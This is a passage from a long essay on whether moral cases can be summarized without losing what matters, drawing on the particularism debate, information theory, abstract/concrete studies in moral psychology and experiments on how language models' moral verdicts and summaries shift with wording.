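Generalists reply that none of this rules out principles. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever note in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate that reasons can depend on context in a regular way. Kant arguably thought that an act's making someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. This view is a rule even though it is holistic. Ridge and McKeever have also argued that moral skill requires such regularity. Practically wise people can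 judge a wide range of new cases reliably, which would be hard to explain unless the considerations that could be reasons, and the conditions that could enable or defeat them, were finite in number.

If so, a complete checklist exists in principle, even if nobody has written it. Critics answer that the argument assumes too much about practical wisdom, because a wise person's skill may also fail in cases that are new enough. The doubt is reasonable, but it applies to the daughter's friend as well as to the checklist.

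Some particularists partly concede to the generalists by accepting that some reasons are default reasons. A broken promise counts against an act unless something stops it from counting, whereas the colour of the father's front door counts only if something special makes it count. Without this distinction, any feature could be a reason in some context, and the door would belong on the checklist as much as the promise. *Turning on Default Reasons* calls this result a flattening of the moral landscape. It argues that most versions of the distinction are either implausible or too weak to prevent the flattening, and recommends giving up the idea that practically anything could be a reason.

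Defaults are useful whatever explains them, and a root question that covers what family advisers normally look for will usually be fair. But a default holds only if nothing interferes, so a summary also has to include anything that interferes. Ridge and McKeever explain that the philosopher Richard Holton builds this condition into the principle itself. In his version, an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one on the facts of the case. Only somebody who knows the facts can tell whether that condition is met, so a helper who receives a one-way summary has to trust that it is.

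People can also learn patterns that they can't state. English speakers notice at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, though they usually can't state the rule it breaks. Generalists use this example to show that immediate perception is compatible with principles. So a person, or a trained model, might also be good at picking out the details that matter without having a list. Dancy has suggested that neural networks show how this could work without principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini built simple networks that classified moral cases and used them to question that suggestion. He thinks short, explicit standards are still useful, because people who argue that two cases are alike need to say in what respect.

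Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that if the cases we call cruel or kind have no common feature that we could describe in neutral terms, general facts that aren't specific to evaluation explain why. If he is right, morality is no harder to summarize than other subjects where we rely on trained judgment, though it may not be easier either.

An unstated pattern has limited use in an amplification tree. A trained reader could use it to choose details well, but only after reading the full account. Ought wanted a written record so that people could check such choices, but nobody could check this one from the record, because the reader couldn't explain why they kept the table and left out the prescriptions.

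### What no later step can restore

Some of the disagreement is about how much a reader can learn from a shortened text, which doesn't depend on what morality is like. Information theory measures that amount in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Let *V* be the right verdict in the daughter's case, which for simplicity is either yes or no. Let *F* be the full account, *S* a summary of it, and *A* the answer that a tree produces from *S*. The entropy *H*(*V*) measures how uncertain the verdict is before anyone reads anything. It is 1 bit if yes and no are equally likely and 0 if the verdict is certain. *H*(*V*|*S*) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the summary. The difference between them is the mutual information, the amount that *S* reveals about *V*:

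*I*(*V*;*S*) = *H*(*V*) − *H*(*V*|*S*).

If the tree knows nothing about this family except *S*, then

*I*(*V*;*A*) ≤ *I*(*V*;*S*) ≤ *I*(*V*;*F*).

This is the data-processing inequality. Its proof is short. We can add up what *S* and *A* together reveal about *V* in either order, so

*I*(*V*;*S*) + *I*(*V*;*A*|*S*) = *I*(*V*;*A*) + *I*(*V*;*S*|*A*).

The second term is what *A* adds for someone who already has *S*. Since the tree used only *S*, this term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so *A* can't reveal more than *S* does. The same reasoning applies to *S* and *F*.

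Suppose that 100 families' accounts are all summarized as the same root question, and that moving the father would be right in 70 cases and wrong in 30. The best the tree can do is answer "yes" every time and be wrong in 30 cases, no matter how many helpers it has.

The inequality applies only if there is a right verdict for the summary to carry information about, which some philosophers would dispute. It holds however much the helpers know about families in general, since from that knowledge they can only infer that "yes" is the better bet. It concerns what a perfect reasoner could learn from a text, but real readers may do worse with a full account than with a summary, as the weaker language models did when an irrelevant story came before the question. So the inequality gives no reason to think that longer texts produce better verdicts. It also stops applying once a helper can ask questions,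 because the answers then depend directly on the full account.

A summary is sufficient if the right verdict can be reached from it as reliably as from the full account. A single word, "yes" or "no", always meets this standard if it gives the answer that the full account shows is most likely to be right. But whoever writes that word has already made the judgment that the tree of subquestions was supposed to produce.

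Other sufficient summaries don't require the writer to answer the question first. If you want to estimate how biased a coin is from 100 tosses, you can throw away the order and keep the number of heads, which reduces 100 bits to about 7. You can do this before estimating anything because you know the tosses are independent. If the person tossing the coin gradually changed their technique, the number of heads would no longer be sufficient, because the order would matter too.

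The dispute between generalists and particularists is partly about whether moral cases resemble the first coin. A generalist who knows that only certain features can matter can ignore the rest. Parts of the daughter's question are like this. A nurse can reduce a month of records to "He missed his tablets nine times" without having any view about care homes. But nobody has a comparable model for interpreting his remark that would tell them which of his habits to ignore.

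### Two facts that are worthless apart

Holism has a simple mathematical counterpart in exclusive-or, an operation whose result depends on whether two inputs match. Suppose the father either agrees to the move or protests, and either means what he says or means the opposite.

| What he says | What he means | Is he willing to move? |
|---|---|---|
| He agrees | What he says | Yes |
| He agrees | The reverse | No |
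| He protests | What he says | No |
| He protests | The reverse | Yes |

If all four rows are equally likely, a helper who knows only that he agreed should still put the chance that he is willing at 50%, because he is willing in one of the two matching rows and unwilling in the other. The same is true of a helper who knows only that he means the opposite of what he says. Each fact alone gives 0 bits of information about his willingness, but together they give 1 bit, which is enough to determine it.

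Suppose the tree gives each detail to a separate helper, who judges whether it bears on what the father wants. Both helpers correctly answer that it doesn't, so the tree discards both details. Testing details in pairs would solve this example, but three facts can be informative together even when no pair of them is. Checking every set of three among forty details would take 9,880 tests.

Even odds are unrealistic, since most people usually mean what they say. Suppose 80% of fathers do, and that agreement and protest are still equally likely. The father's words alone then provide 0.28 bits, and a helper who takes them literally will be right four times out of five. Whether he means what he says still provides 0 bits alone, but it provides 0.72 bits to someone who already knows what he said. A tree that rates details one at a time will therefore keep his words and discard the fact that explains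 them, which is roughly what happened to the remark and the place at the table. His words behave like a default reason here, and the discarded fact interferes with that default.

The example's four rows are a complete rule, which supports the generalist claim that reasons can be as holistic as Dancy says and still be codified. But a helper needs both facts to use the rule. Real cases are also less tidy. The place at the table is only weak evidence that the father's words were polite, and a helper who knows something about proud old men may suspect that they were even without this evidence.

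### Asking for one detail in 200

Suppose next that the daughter's pages contain the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has offered to move in with her father. A helper will need one of these answers, but the person writing the summary doesn't know which. Computer scientists call this the INDEX problem. In the version in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025), Alice has a string of *n* bits and Bob has a number *i*. Alice sends Bob a single message, and he has to work out the *i*th bit. As *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) explains, Alice can't send only the bit he needs, because she doesn't know which one it is.

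If Bob must be right with probability *p* whichever bit he needs, Ambainis and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, prove that the message needs at least (1 − *H*(*p*))*n* bits. Here

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

is the uncertainty that remains about a yes-or-no question when one's answer is right with probability *p*. For 90% reliability it is 0.469 bits. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) gives the intuition. Bob starts out lacking 1 bit about each detail and ends up lacking only 0.469, so the message must have supplied the other 0.531. The details are independent, so nothing he learns about one helps with another, and the total is 200 × 0.531, or about 106 bits.

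That figure is a minimum. A code in *Classical codes violate the conjectured square-root bound for quantum random access codes* (2026) needs at most 7 log₂ *n* bits more, for a total of at most about 160 here. Codes like this spread every detail across the whole message, so no ordinary reader could use one. A person writing plain English could copy out 160 of the details and leave Bob to guess the other 40. Bob would be right 90% of the time on average, but only half the time about those 40.

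If Bob can ask Alice about the detail he needs, he only has to send her its number, which takes about log₂ *n* bits (Roughgarden, 2015, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*). Eight bits are enough to pick out one detail in 200, and her answer takes one more. The best mathematical argument for pointers is that asking takes about 9 bits and is always right, while a summary that is wrong one time in ten takes at least 106 bits.

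A single AI reader faces the same difficulty. Transformers, the models behind most chatbots, store data about every piece of text they process, so their memory grows with the length of the text. Haris and Onak used INDEX to prove that no method can shrink this memory substantially for all possible inputs and still give approximately correct results. In their proof, Alice stores her bits as if they were text and Bob looks one up, so a much smaller memory would solve INDEX with fewer bits than it requires. Knowing that only a few stored items will matter doesn't help if they follow no pattern. Haris and Onak conclude that compression has to exploit structure in the data, and a generalist would give the same advice to the person summarizing the daughter's pages.

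Real details are rarely independent, so a reader who learns that the father has fallen twice can guess that he is unsteady on his feet. They also aren't equally likely to be true or false. If each of the 200 holds for only one family in twenty, a helper who receives no summary can answer "no" to every question and be right 95% of the time. That meets the 90% standard, but every error misses something unusual about the family. A summary can therefore look reliable on average and still miss the details that Nussbaum cares about.

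The most important difference is that somebody gives Bob his number, so he knows which detail he needs before he asks. If the daughter had known which detail would matter, she could have put it in the root question, and if a helper had known, it could have asked her. The brother's offer is harder because neither of them knew. A helper could ask about all 200 details, but that would take 1,800 bits at 9 bits each, when the daughter could send the whole list in 200. It could also ask whether there is anything else it should know, but then she would have to judge what matters, and she may think of the offer only as an old family joke.

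Dancy's account of experience suggests something in between. A helper who has seen many families might have ten things worth checking, and could ask about all of them using 90 bits. That is fewer than the best one-way summary needs, and it works whenever the crucial detail is among the ten. The value of asking back therefore depends on how well the helper can know in advance which details might matter, which is what McDowell and the generalists disagree about.

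### Losses over several levels

Summarizing summaries makes the problem worse. If each rewrite keeps each detail with probability 0.9, independently of other details and rewrites, a single detail has a 59% chance of surviving five rewrites (0.9⁵). When two details are informative only together, as in the exclusive-or example, both have to survive, and the chance falls to 35%. A single detail would have a 90% chance of surviving five rewrites only if each rewrite kept it about 98% of the time.

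The calculation assumes that all details are equally easy to lose. Suppose instead that writers always keep half of the details, including the diagnosis, and have an 80% chance of keeping each of the others in each rewrite. The average survival rate after one rewrite is still 90%. After five rewrites it is 66%, higher than the 59% in the original calculation, but each detail in the vulnerable half has only a 33% chance of surviving.

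Helpers can sometimes fill a gap from general knowledge. A helper who reads "early dementia" will assume some forgetfulness even if every mention of it was dropped along the way. This works for typical details but can mislead when the family is an exception. A pointer avoids the problem if the last helper opens it.

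## Whether a changed description changes the verdict

A lost detail changes the verdict only if the judge would have decided differently with it. Researchers can test for this by describing each case in two ways and counting how often the verdict flips. If flips are rare, a tree of helpers could lose most of the details of the daughter's situation and still give her the same answer as a friend who had read them all.

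### One question asked two ways

Some of the largest changes appear in experiments that ask some people a general question and others the same question about a particular person. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) had students at the University of Utah imagine Universe A, where earlier events completely determine everything that happens, including every human decision. Some students were asked whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% of them said Bill was fully morally responsible.

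If nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be either. Nichols and Knobe wondered whether the longer story had made students forget which universe Bill lived in, so they tried a one-sentence version in which he stabs his family. Half the students still thought he could be fully responsible.

An amplification tree could easily run into this conflict. Suppose someone splits the question about Bill and asks one helper whether anyone in Universe A can be fully responsible for what they do. The helper says no, and the root node concludes that Bill isn't responsible. Most of the students would accept each step, but most of those who read Bill's story would reject the conclusion.

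People's views about what others deserve show a similar split. Many political philosophers hold that nobody deserves what they owe to luck, which John Rawls called one of the fixed points of our considered judgments. Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols tested this belief in *Is Desert in the Details?* (2010), and Giberson (2008) reproduces a description of their questions in *Fairness Reasoning in the Abstract and the Concrete*. They asked some people whether it is fair that those with genetic advantages earn more solely because of those advantages. Others read about Amy and Beth, who both want to be jazz singers and practise equally hard, though Beth has the better natural voice. People were more willing to accept the inequality in Beth's case. But they may have been responding to her hard work, a relevant fact that the general question leaves out.

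Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Struchiner, Almeida and Hannikainen (2020), in *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, put legal questions to lay people and professional judges in Brazil. Both groups sometimes reached one conclusion about the general issue and the opposite about a particular case. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?*, repeated the experiment in Poland, where judges have a reputation for keeping to the letter of the law. They gave each of 72 judges, 183 law students and 86 other students four disputes at one of three levels of detail.

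In one dispute, the state pays only for medicines on an official list unless a minister agrees to an exception. In the general version, people judged whether courts should annul the minister's refusal when a medicine is necessary to cure specific individuals. The second version described an unnamed woman who needed an unlisted medicine and couldn't afford it. The third added her name, age and home town, and named the disease and the medicine. Another dispute drew on the case of Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism who challenged a ban on shows in which people threw him. The table gives the share of people who chose the outcome that Bystranowski and colleagues expected more detail to encourage.

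| Outcome | General question | Particular case | Particular case with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a foreign exam result without the required certificate | 39% | 39% | 49% |
| Make an exception to a height rule | 28% | 29% | 39% |
| Pay for the unlisted medicine | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Uphold the ban, to protect human dignity | 20% | 61% | 53% |

Across all four disputes, the share rose from 36% to 44% and then to 48%. Bystranowski and colleagues found no sign that the effect was weaker among judges than among lay people, or in Poland than in Brazil. But the effect differed greatly between disputes. The dignity case changed by 41 points with the first addition of detail, while support for paying for the medicine fell slightly. If detail worked simply by arousing sympathy, the sick woman's case should have shown the effect most clearly. Many of these figures come from only dozens of people,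 so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Bystranowski and colleagues also note that a multi-laboratory project reproduced the results of some other studies of the contrast between abstract and concrete questions. So the contrast is real, though its size depends heavily on the case.

### Which answer to trust

One explanation is that concrete details distort judgment. People hold a general view about responsibility, but Bill's crime makes them too angry to apply it. Nichols and Knobe tested this by asking about two particular people in Universe A, a rapist and a man who cheats on his taxes. *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology* (Mandelbaum and Ripley, 2012) reports that 64% thought the rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23% thought the tax cheat could. The questions were equally concrete, so Nichols and Knobe concluded that emotion was at work.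 They cite an earlier experiment in which people who had watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager judged unrelated cases of negligence more harshly. On this view, removing Bill's crime from the question protects the helper from a bias.

The other explanation is that abstraction hides something people need to judge well. Nichols and Knobe point out that people with certain emotional deficits sometimes make bizarre moral judgments, which suggests that feeling may be part of ordinary moral competence. Nussbaum would welcome this explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the concrete answers are correct. Nichols and Knobe also observe that people can faithfully apply their own faulty standards, as they often do when estimating probabilities.

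Mandelbaum and Ripley doubt that emotion explains the difference. They cite a study in which patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion answered Nichols and Knobe's questions much as healthy people did. They propose instead that people believe someone must be responsible whenever a norm is broken, and that Bill's story includes a broken norm while the general question doesn't. They add that detail alone would make no difference, since nobody would hold a woman more responsible for buttering bread because a story said she did it slowly, in a hallway, with a paring knife.

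If they are right, a short text can preserve what matters as long as it includes the wrong that somebody did. In one of their experiments, a man called Dennis has a neurological condition that makes him "behave in certain ways". People held him more responsible when the text said instead that the condition had caused him to rape women. A few words changed people's judgments, so including the right fact would have helped the reader more than adding length.

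Psychologists haven't settled which explanation is right. Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) describe a continuing debate over people's beliefs about determinism and responsibility, and suggest that people's answers may depend less on determinism than on the moral features of the story. Struchiner and colleagues let people compare the general question with the particular case, and found no consistent pattern in whether they then reconciled their two answers. So people don't reliably regard the discrepancy as a mistake.

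People may sometimes have reason to judge a general question differently from a particular case. Someone who says that courts should annul a certain kind of refusal is endorsing a policy for many cases they know nothing about, which Hare thought was harder than deciding a single case. The daughter's root question already concerns one family, so these experiments bear more on a subquestion such as whether a promise to the dead can ever bind anyone. To learn what happens when a particular case loses some of its details, researchers have to edit such cases.

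### Small edits to real dilemmas

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum about personal quarrels that Shaw and colleagues also used. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models then gave 129,156 judgments on the rewritten posts, choosing whether the writer, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or declining to decide.

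Three edits were superficial. Gemini removed one sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant sentence, for example about the weather. Six edits added or changed a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The last two changed the point of view. One kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon, so the post ended with "Am I at fault?". The other retold the post in the third person, with the writer as "the main person".

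The table gives the share of verdicts that differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post. For comparison, the first column gives the share of unedited posts on which three identical runs did not all produce the same verdict.

| Model | No edit | Superficial edit | Persuasive remark | New point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
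| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Superficial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard as largely within the models' own inconsistency rate of 4% to 13%. This counts against Nussbaum, because if moral judgment depended on fine detail throughout, removing a sentence from a story should change the verdict more often.

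These edits may still have some effect. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, changed its verdict after 7.3% of superficial edits, while its three identical runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts, and a single repeat run would differ from the majority verdict even less often. A summary also removes far more than one sentence. If each deletion independently had a 3% chance of changing the verdict, 20 deletions would change it at least once in about 46% of cases. Real deletions may not add up like this, since one can undo the effect of another, but a low rate for single sentences is weak evidence about a summary that keeps 40 words out of several pages.

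The edits were also mild by design. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told Gemini to preserve the core moral conflict, and two reviewers who checked 100 rewritten posts agreed that every one did. Gemini also had the whole post when it chose what to delete. The low rate of changed verdicts therefore shows that a competent editor can usually find a sentence to remove safely, but not that a writer who has to cut nearly everything will cut the right things.

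Even this careful procedure sometimes failed. In one post about body image, Gemini removed an opening sentence that gave the writer's height, age and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. A person's size could easily look like background, as the place at the table does in the daughter's account.

Her root question resembles the third-person edit more than a deletion, because somebody has rewritten her story as a neutral question about "a widowed man" and "his daughter". That edit changed 27.3% of verdicts while keeping the conflict intact, and it moved the models towards more confident explanations. If the same happens in a tree, a helper who reads a neutral version may answer with less hesitation than one who reads the daughter's own words.

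But it is hard to tell what the models were responding to. The other change of point of view kept the word "I" and still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Removing the forum's jargon may therefore explain much of the effect, perhaps because the jargon makes a model more likely to give the forum's usual verdict, which favours the writer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly alter how much choice a person seems to have, or how close two people seem. In one example, "he" became "their partner", so the story no longer gave the partner's sex. Some verdicts may have changed because the story lost information, and others only because its style changed.

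The average across all posts also includes many easy cases. Edits changed only 8.9% of the verdicts that originally blamed the other party, but 54% of those that originally found nobody at fault. In one such post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched to blaming him. The daughter's question, in which several decent people want different things, is probably also a case where an edit could easily change the verdict.

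### How the question is put to the judge

The models' verdicts depended on the form of the request as well as on the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured ways of asking: verdict before explanation, explanation before verdict, and the same instructions in a separate system message. On a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts, about as many as a new point of view did.

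When the models received the post without instructions, they blamed the writer in 9.2% of responses, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict first. Many responses only offered advice or reassurance. Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts. Part of the drop may come from this sorting, since two human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of a sample.

An amplification tree always changes how the question is presented, because it collects answers to subquestions before anyone gives a verdict. If a tree and a single judge disagree about the daughter's father, that change may be the cause, rather than the summaries. A fair test would give the single judge the full account and the same subquestions in the same order.

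All four models are old by late 2026; the newest, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Overall, these models changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the 1,200 posts, so longer reasoning did not remove the problem in that generation.

### Added consequences, feelings and relationships

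Changes that ought to matter are a separate test, and here a judge who never changes their mind is doing something wrong. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer then varied the description in three ways:

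- They stated the benefit of breaking the rule, for example that it would prevent greater loss of life.
- They described the victims' suffering vividly, for example with terrified screams.
- They replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, for example "your family".

Twenty-two models answered the dilemmas, with 60 answers per version to average out the effects of wording and order. With added context, nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that firmly followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a model's answer to a bare question poorly predicted how much added context would shift it.

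Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Changing the relationship shifted people's judgments most, by 12.2 points, followed by changing the suffering (10.5) and the consequences (8.3). Most of the models shifted most when the consequences changed. GPT-4o mini matched people's original judgments on 65% of the dilemmas, but when the relationship changed, the correlation between its shifts and theirs was only 0.28.

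Testing a summary only on models can miss what the summary loses. If it replaces "my father" with "a widowed man" and a model's verdict stays the same, a person's verdict might still change, because the model may give the relationship less weight than people do. A tree that learns from such models might then lose a consideration that matters to the people it serves.

These models include somewhat newer ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic reacted less to the added context than older ones did, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek reacted more. Current closed models may therefore change their verdicts less often than the older ones in these experiments. That is good when the added context is a remark about the weather, but it may be a fault when the added context is that the hostage is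 one's own child.

### Verdicts as a story arrives

An edited case has only two versions, but in *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) followed models' judgments through a whole story. They took 100 posts from the same Reddit forum and had a model divide each into short segments, usually about eight, and rate each segment from 1 (an incidental detail) to 5 (a detail that could decide or reverse the verdict). They then showed the evaluated model the segments in order, and after each one measured the probability it gave to the poster's being at fault. They compared these probabilities with the verdict of the most upvoted comment.

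Background made up 58% of the segments in the first third of the stories. Actions and the highest-rated segments came mostly in the middle. In posts where the community blamed the poster, evidence against the poster rose gradually from 26% of segments in the first third to 54% in the last. A helper who read only the opening of such a post would miss most of that evidence.

In one version of the experiment, a simulated poster told the story in conversation. The table gives the probability of fault at the first and last measurements, when the poster spoke neutrally.

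| Model | Community blamed the poster | Community did not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B) | 45% → 50% | 44% → 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 63% → 16% | 46% → 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 38% → 24% | 33% → 16% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 63% → 36% | 46% → 6% |

With the extra segments, the largest Llama model got somewhat better at telling the cases apart. At the start, its probability of fault was 17 points higher for posters the community blamed than for the others, and by the end the gap was 30 points. But it still moved towards excusing people as the evidence against them arrived. The 14B Qwen model became much more certain that posters were innocent but no better at telling the cases apart, and its gap shrank from 17 points to 9.

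Part of the models' bias toward the poster came from the conversational format, since they were less inclined to side with the poster when they received the same segments as plain text and did not reply. Larger models overcame more of this bias as the story went on. The community blamed the poster in only 14 of the 100 posts, and the models were small ones from 2024 families, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current system would handle the daughter's pages.

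The importance ratings raise a more lasting problem. The model assigned them after reading the whole post. It also had to mark which way each segment would push a judge who heard nothing else, which is close to the test of relevance that Dancy rejects. By that standard, the place at the table is background and "do whatever is easiest for you" favours the move. Samanta and colleagues revealed all the segments in story order, including the low-rated ones. A further experiment could leave those out and test whether people who read the rest reach the same verdict as people who read everything.

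### Limits of counting flips

A changed description can alter the rest of a model's answer without changing the verdict. Samanta and colleagues had simulated posters speak neutrally, apologise or defend themselves, and found no significant effect on the final verdict once they gave blamed and blameless posters equal weight. But when posters the community had blamed apologised, models told them they weren't at fault in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% when they spoke in other ways. Models also showed defensive posters more sympathy, to the other party's detriment.

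Someone counting changed verdicts would record no change there. They would also miss most of what Nussbaum finds in the parting of Maggie and Adam, where the manner of the act matters more than the decision. To detect such differences, researchers would have to compare the reasons and the advice as well as the verdicts.

Counting flips also gives many changes the wrong weight. If a detail raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 40%, the verdict stays the same even though the judge is far less sure. Other changes flip the verdict but matter little. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, 42% of the flips left the writer on the same side of the line between blamed and excused, as when "the other party is at fault" became "no one is at fault".

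A stable verdict doesn't show good judgment either. A model that blamed the other party in every quarrel would never change its verdict, and it would usually agree with a forum that tends to do the same. Shaw and colleagues could treat a changed verdict as an error because their cases were clear and the stories they added were irrelevant. The daughter's question has no agreed answer, and people dispute which details are irrelevant. If a judge says "yes" after reading the root question and "no" after reading her pages, the judge may have corrected a mistake or merely been swayed. Even the Reddit verdicts that Samanta and colleagues used as the right answers come from people who had read only the poster's side.

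## What summaries leave out and whether the omissions follow a pattern

Having several people word the daughter's question helps only if they leave out different details, so it matters whether summaries tend to omit the same kinds of details. Medical ethicists debated this long before language models could write summaries, and several research teams have recently measured it in machine summaries.

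### Cases written to suit a theory

Medical ethics relies heavily on short written cases. Whoever writes a case decides where it begins and ends, whose point of view it takes and who gets to speak. In *The Fiction of Bioethics* (1999), Tod Chambers, a scholar of medical humanities, argues that these choices tend to reflect the writer's own moral theory, which the finished case then seems to support. He therefore doesn't consider cases neutral records against which people can test a moral theory.

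Chambers compared several published versions of the case of Donald "Dax" Cowart. In 1973, a gas explosion in Texas killed Cowart's father and burned Cowart over about two thirds of his body. He lost his sight and much of the use of his hands. During months of agonising treatment, he repeatedly asked his doctors to stop and let him die. A psychiatrist judged him competent to decide, but the doctors kept treating him. Cowart later became a lawyer and married, and he still said the doctors should have let him refuse treatment.

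A writer who thinks a patient's choice should be decisive can end the summary with the psychiatrist's judgment, while one who thinks doctors should act for the patient's good can add the law degree and the marriage. Both versions may be accurate and still omit how poorly the doctors controlled his pain. That fact raises the possibility of continuing treatment with far better pain relief, which is left out when the question is only whether to stop or continue. The daughter's root question leaves out her brother's offer in the same way.

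The bioethicist Dena Davis recommends longer cases. In "Rich Cases" (1991), she borrows the idea of thick description from anthropology, which includes the context that gives people's actions their meaning. Readers who disagree with the writer can find material for another interpretation in a rich case, but little in a thin one.

Chambers and Davis interpret cases rather than count omissions, so their work can't show how common the problem is. It does suggest that writers with different theories will leave out different things. Three people wording the daughter's question might therefore make up for one another's omissions if they had different moral outlooks, but might not if they had the same training.

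### Five ways to tidy a situation

Other omissions may come from the form of a short case, whatever theory its writer holds. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe five editorial moves that turn an untidy situation into the kind of vignette researchers use to test AI models. The root question about the care home contains all five:

1. The writer keeps only details whose moral importance is unmistakable. The dementia and the promise stay, and the brother's offer goes.
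2. The writer chooses words that already imply a judgment, such as "steal" or "save". Here the word is "promised", which tells readers that the daughter owes something before they know what she said.
3. The writer frames the situation as a dilemma that ends in a forced choice. "May she move him into a care home?" allows only yes or no.
4. The writer removes things that might catch the eye but seem morally irrelevant, such as the weather or the décor. A place laid at a table looks like décor.
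5. The writer relies on readers to assume that everything in the text is there for a reason. The father's remark comes just before the question, so readers will probably take it as his permission.

Some of these moves remove details, and others change how readers understand the rest, so a checker who compared the root question with the daughter's pages would find nothing false in the question.

Kilov and colleagues base the list on how researchers write vignettes, not on a count of omissions. They also found that several models did worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant details when irrelevant ones were included, so a summarizer who removes the irrelevant details has already done part of the judge's task. If most people who summarize moral problems simplify them in these ways, their summaries will all lean towards familiar moral categories and a closed set of options.

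### Dropped qualifications

The clearest evidence that omissions tend in one direction comes from summaries of science. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, used the present tense, or recommended an action, and as restricted otherwise.

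One abstract, for example, reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarized this as a claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

Peters and Chin-Yee gave the newer models 100 medical abstracts, 80 with restricted conclusions and 20 with broad ones. The table shows how often each model changed one kind into the other when prompted simply to summarize.

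| Model | Restricted conclusions made broad | Broad conclusions made restricted |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 (70B) | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

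A model that changed conclusions at random would have similar percentages in both columns. Claude 3.5 comes close, while LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o mostly made conclusions broader. The right-hand percentages are imprecise because they come from only 20 abstracts, but chance can't plausibly explain the largest gaps between the columns.

Generating more summaries doesn't solve a problem this common. If ChatGPT-4o broadens any restricted conclusion 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, a reader who goes by the majority of three summaries will get the broad version 65% of the time. With nine summaries, that rises to 73%.

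A summary can shorten a text without broadening its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the experts' summaries.

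The study didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified, and a change of tense is sometimes only a matter of style. But in the daughter's tree, a similar change was harmful because it turned something the father said once into a lasting fact about what he wants.

### Tone and quotations

A journalist can write that campaigners criticised a government's climate plan, or quote them condemning it. Both may be accurate, but readers of the quotation also learn how strongly the campaigners felt. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, tested whether summaries preserve this kind of moral wording. They took a test set of 60 from 400 news articles in which human annotators had marked the morally loaded words, and had three models summarize each test article in up to 200 words.

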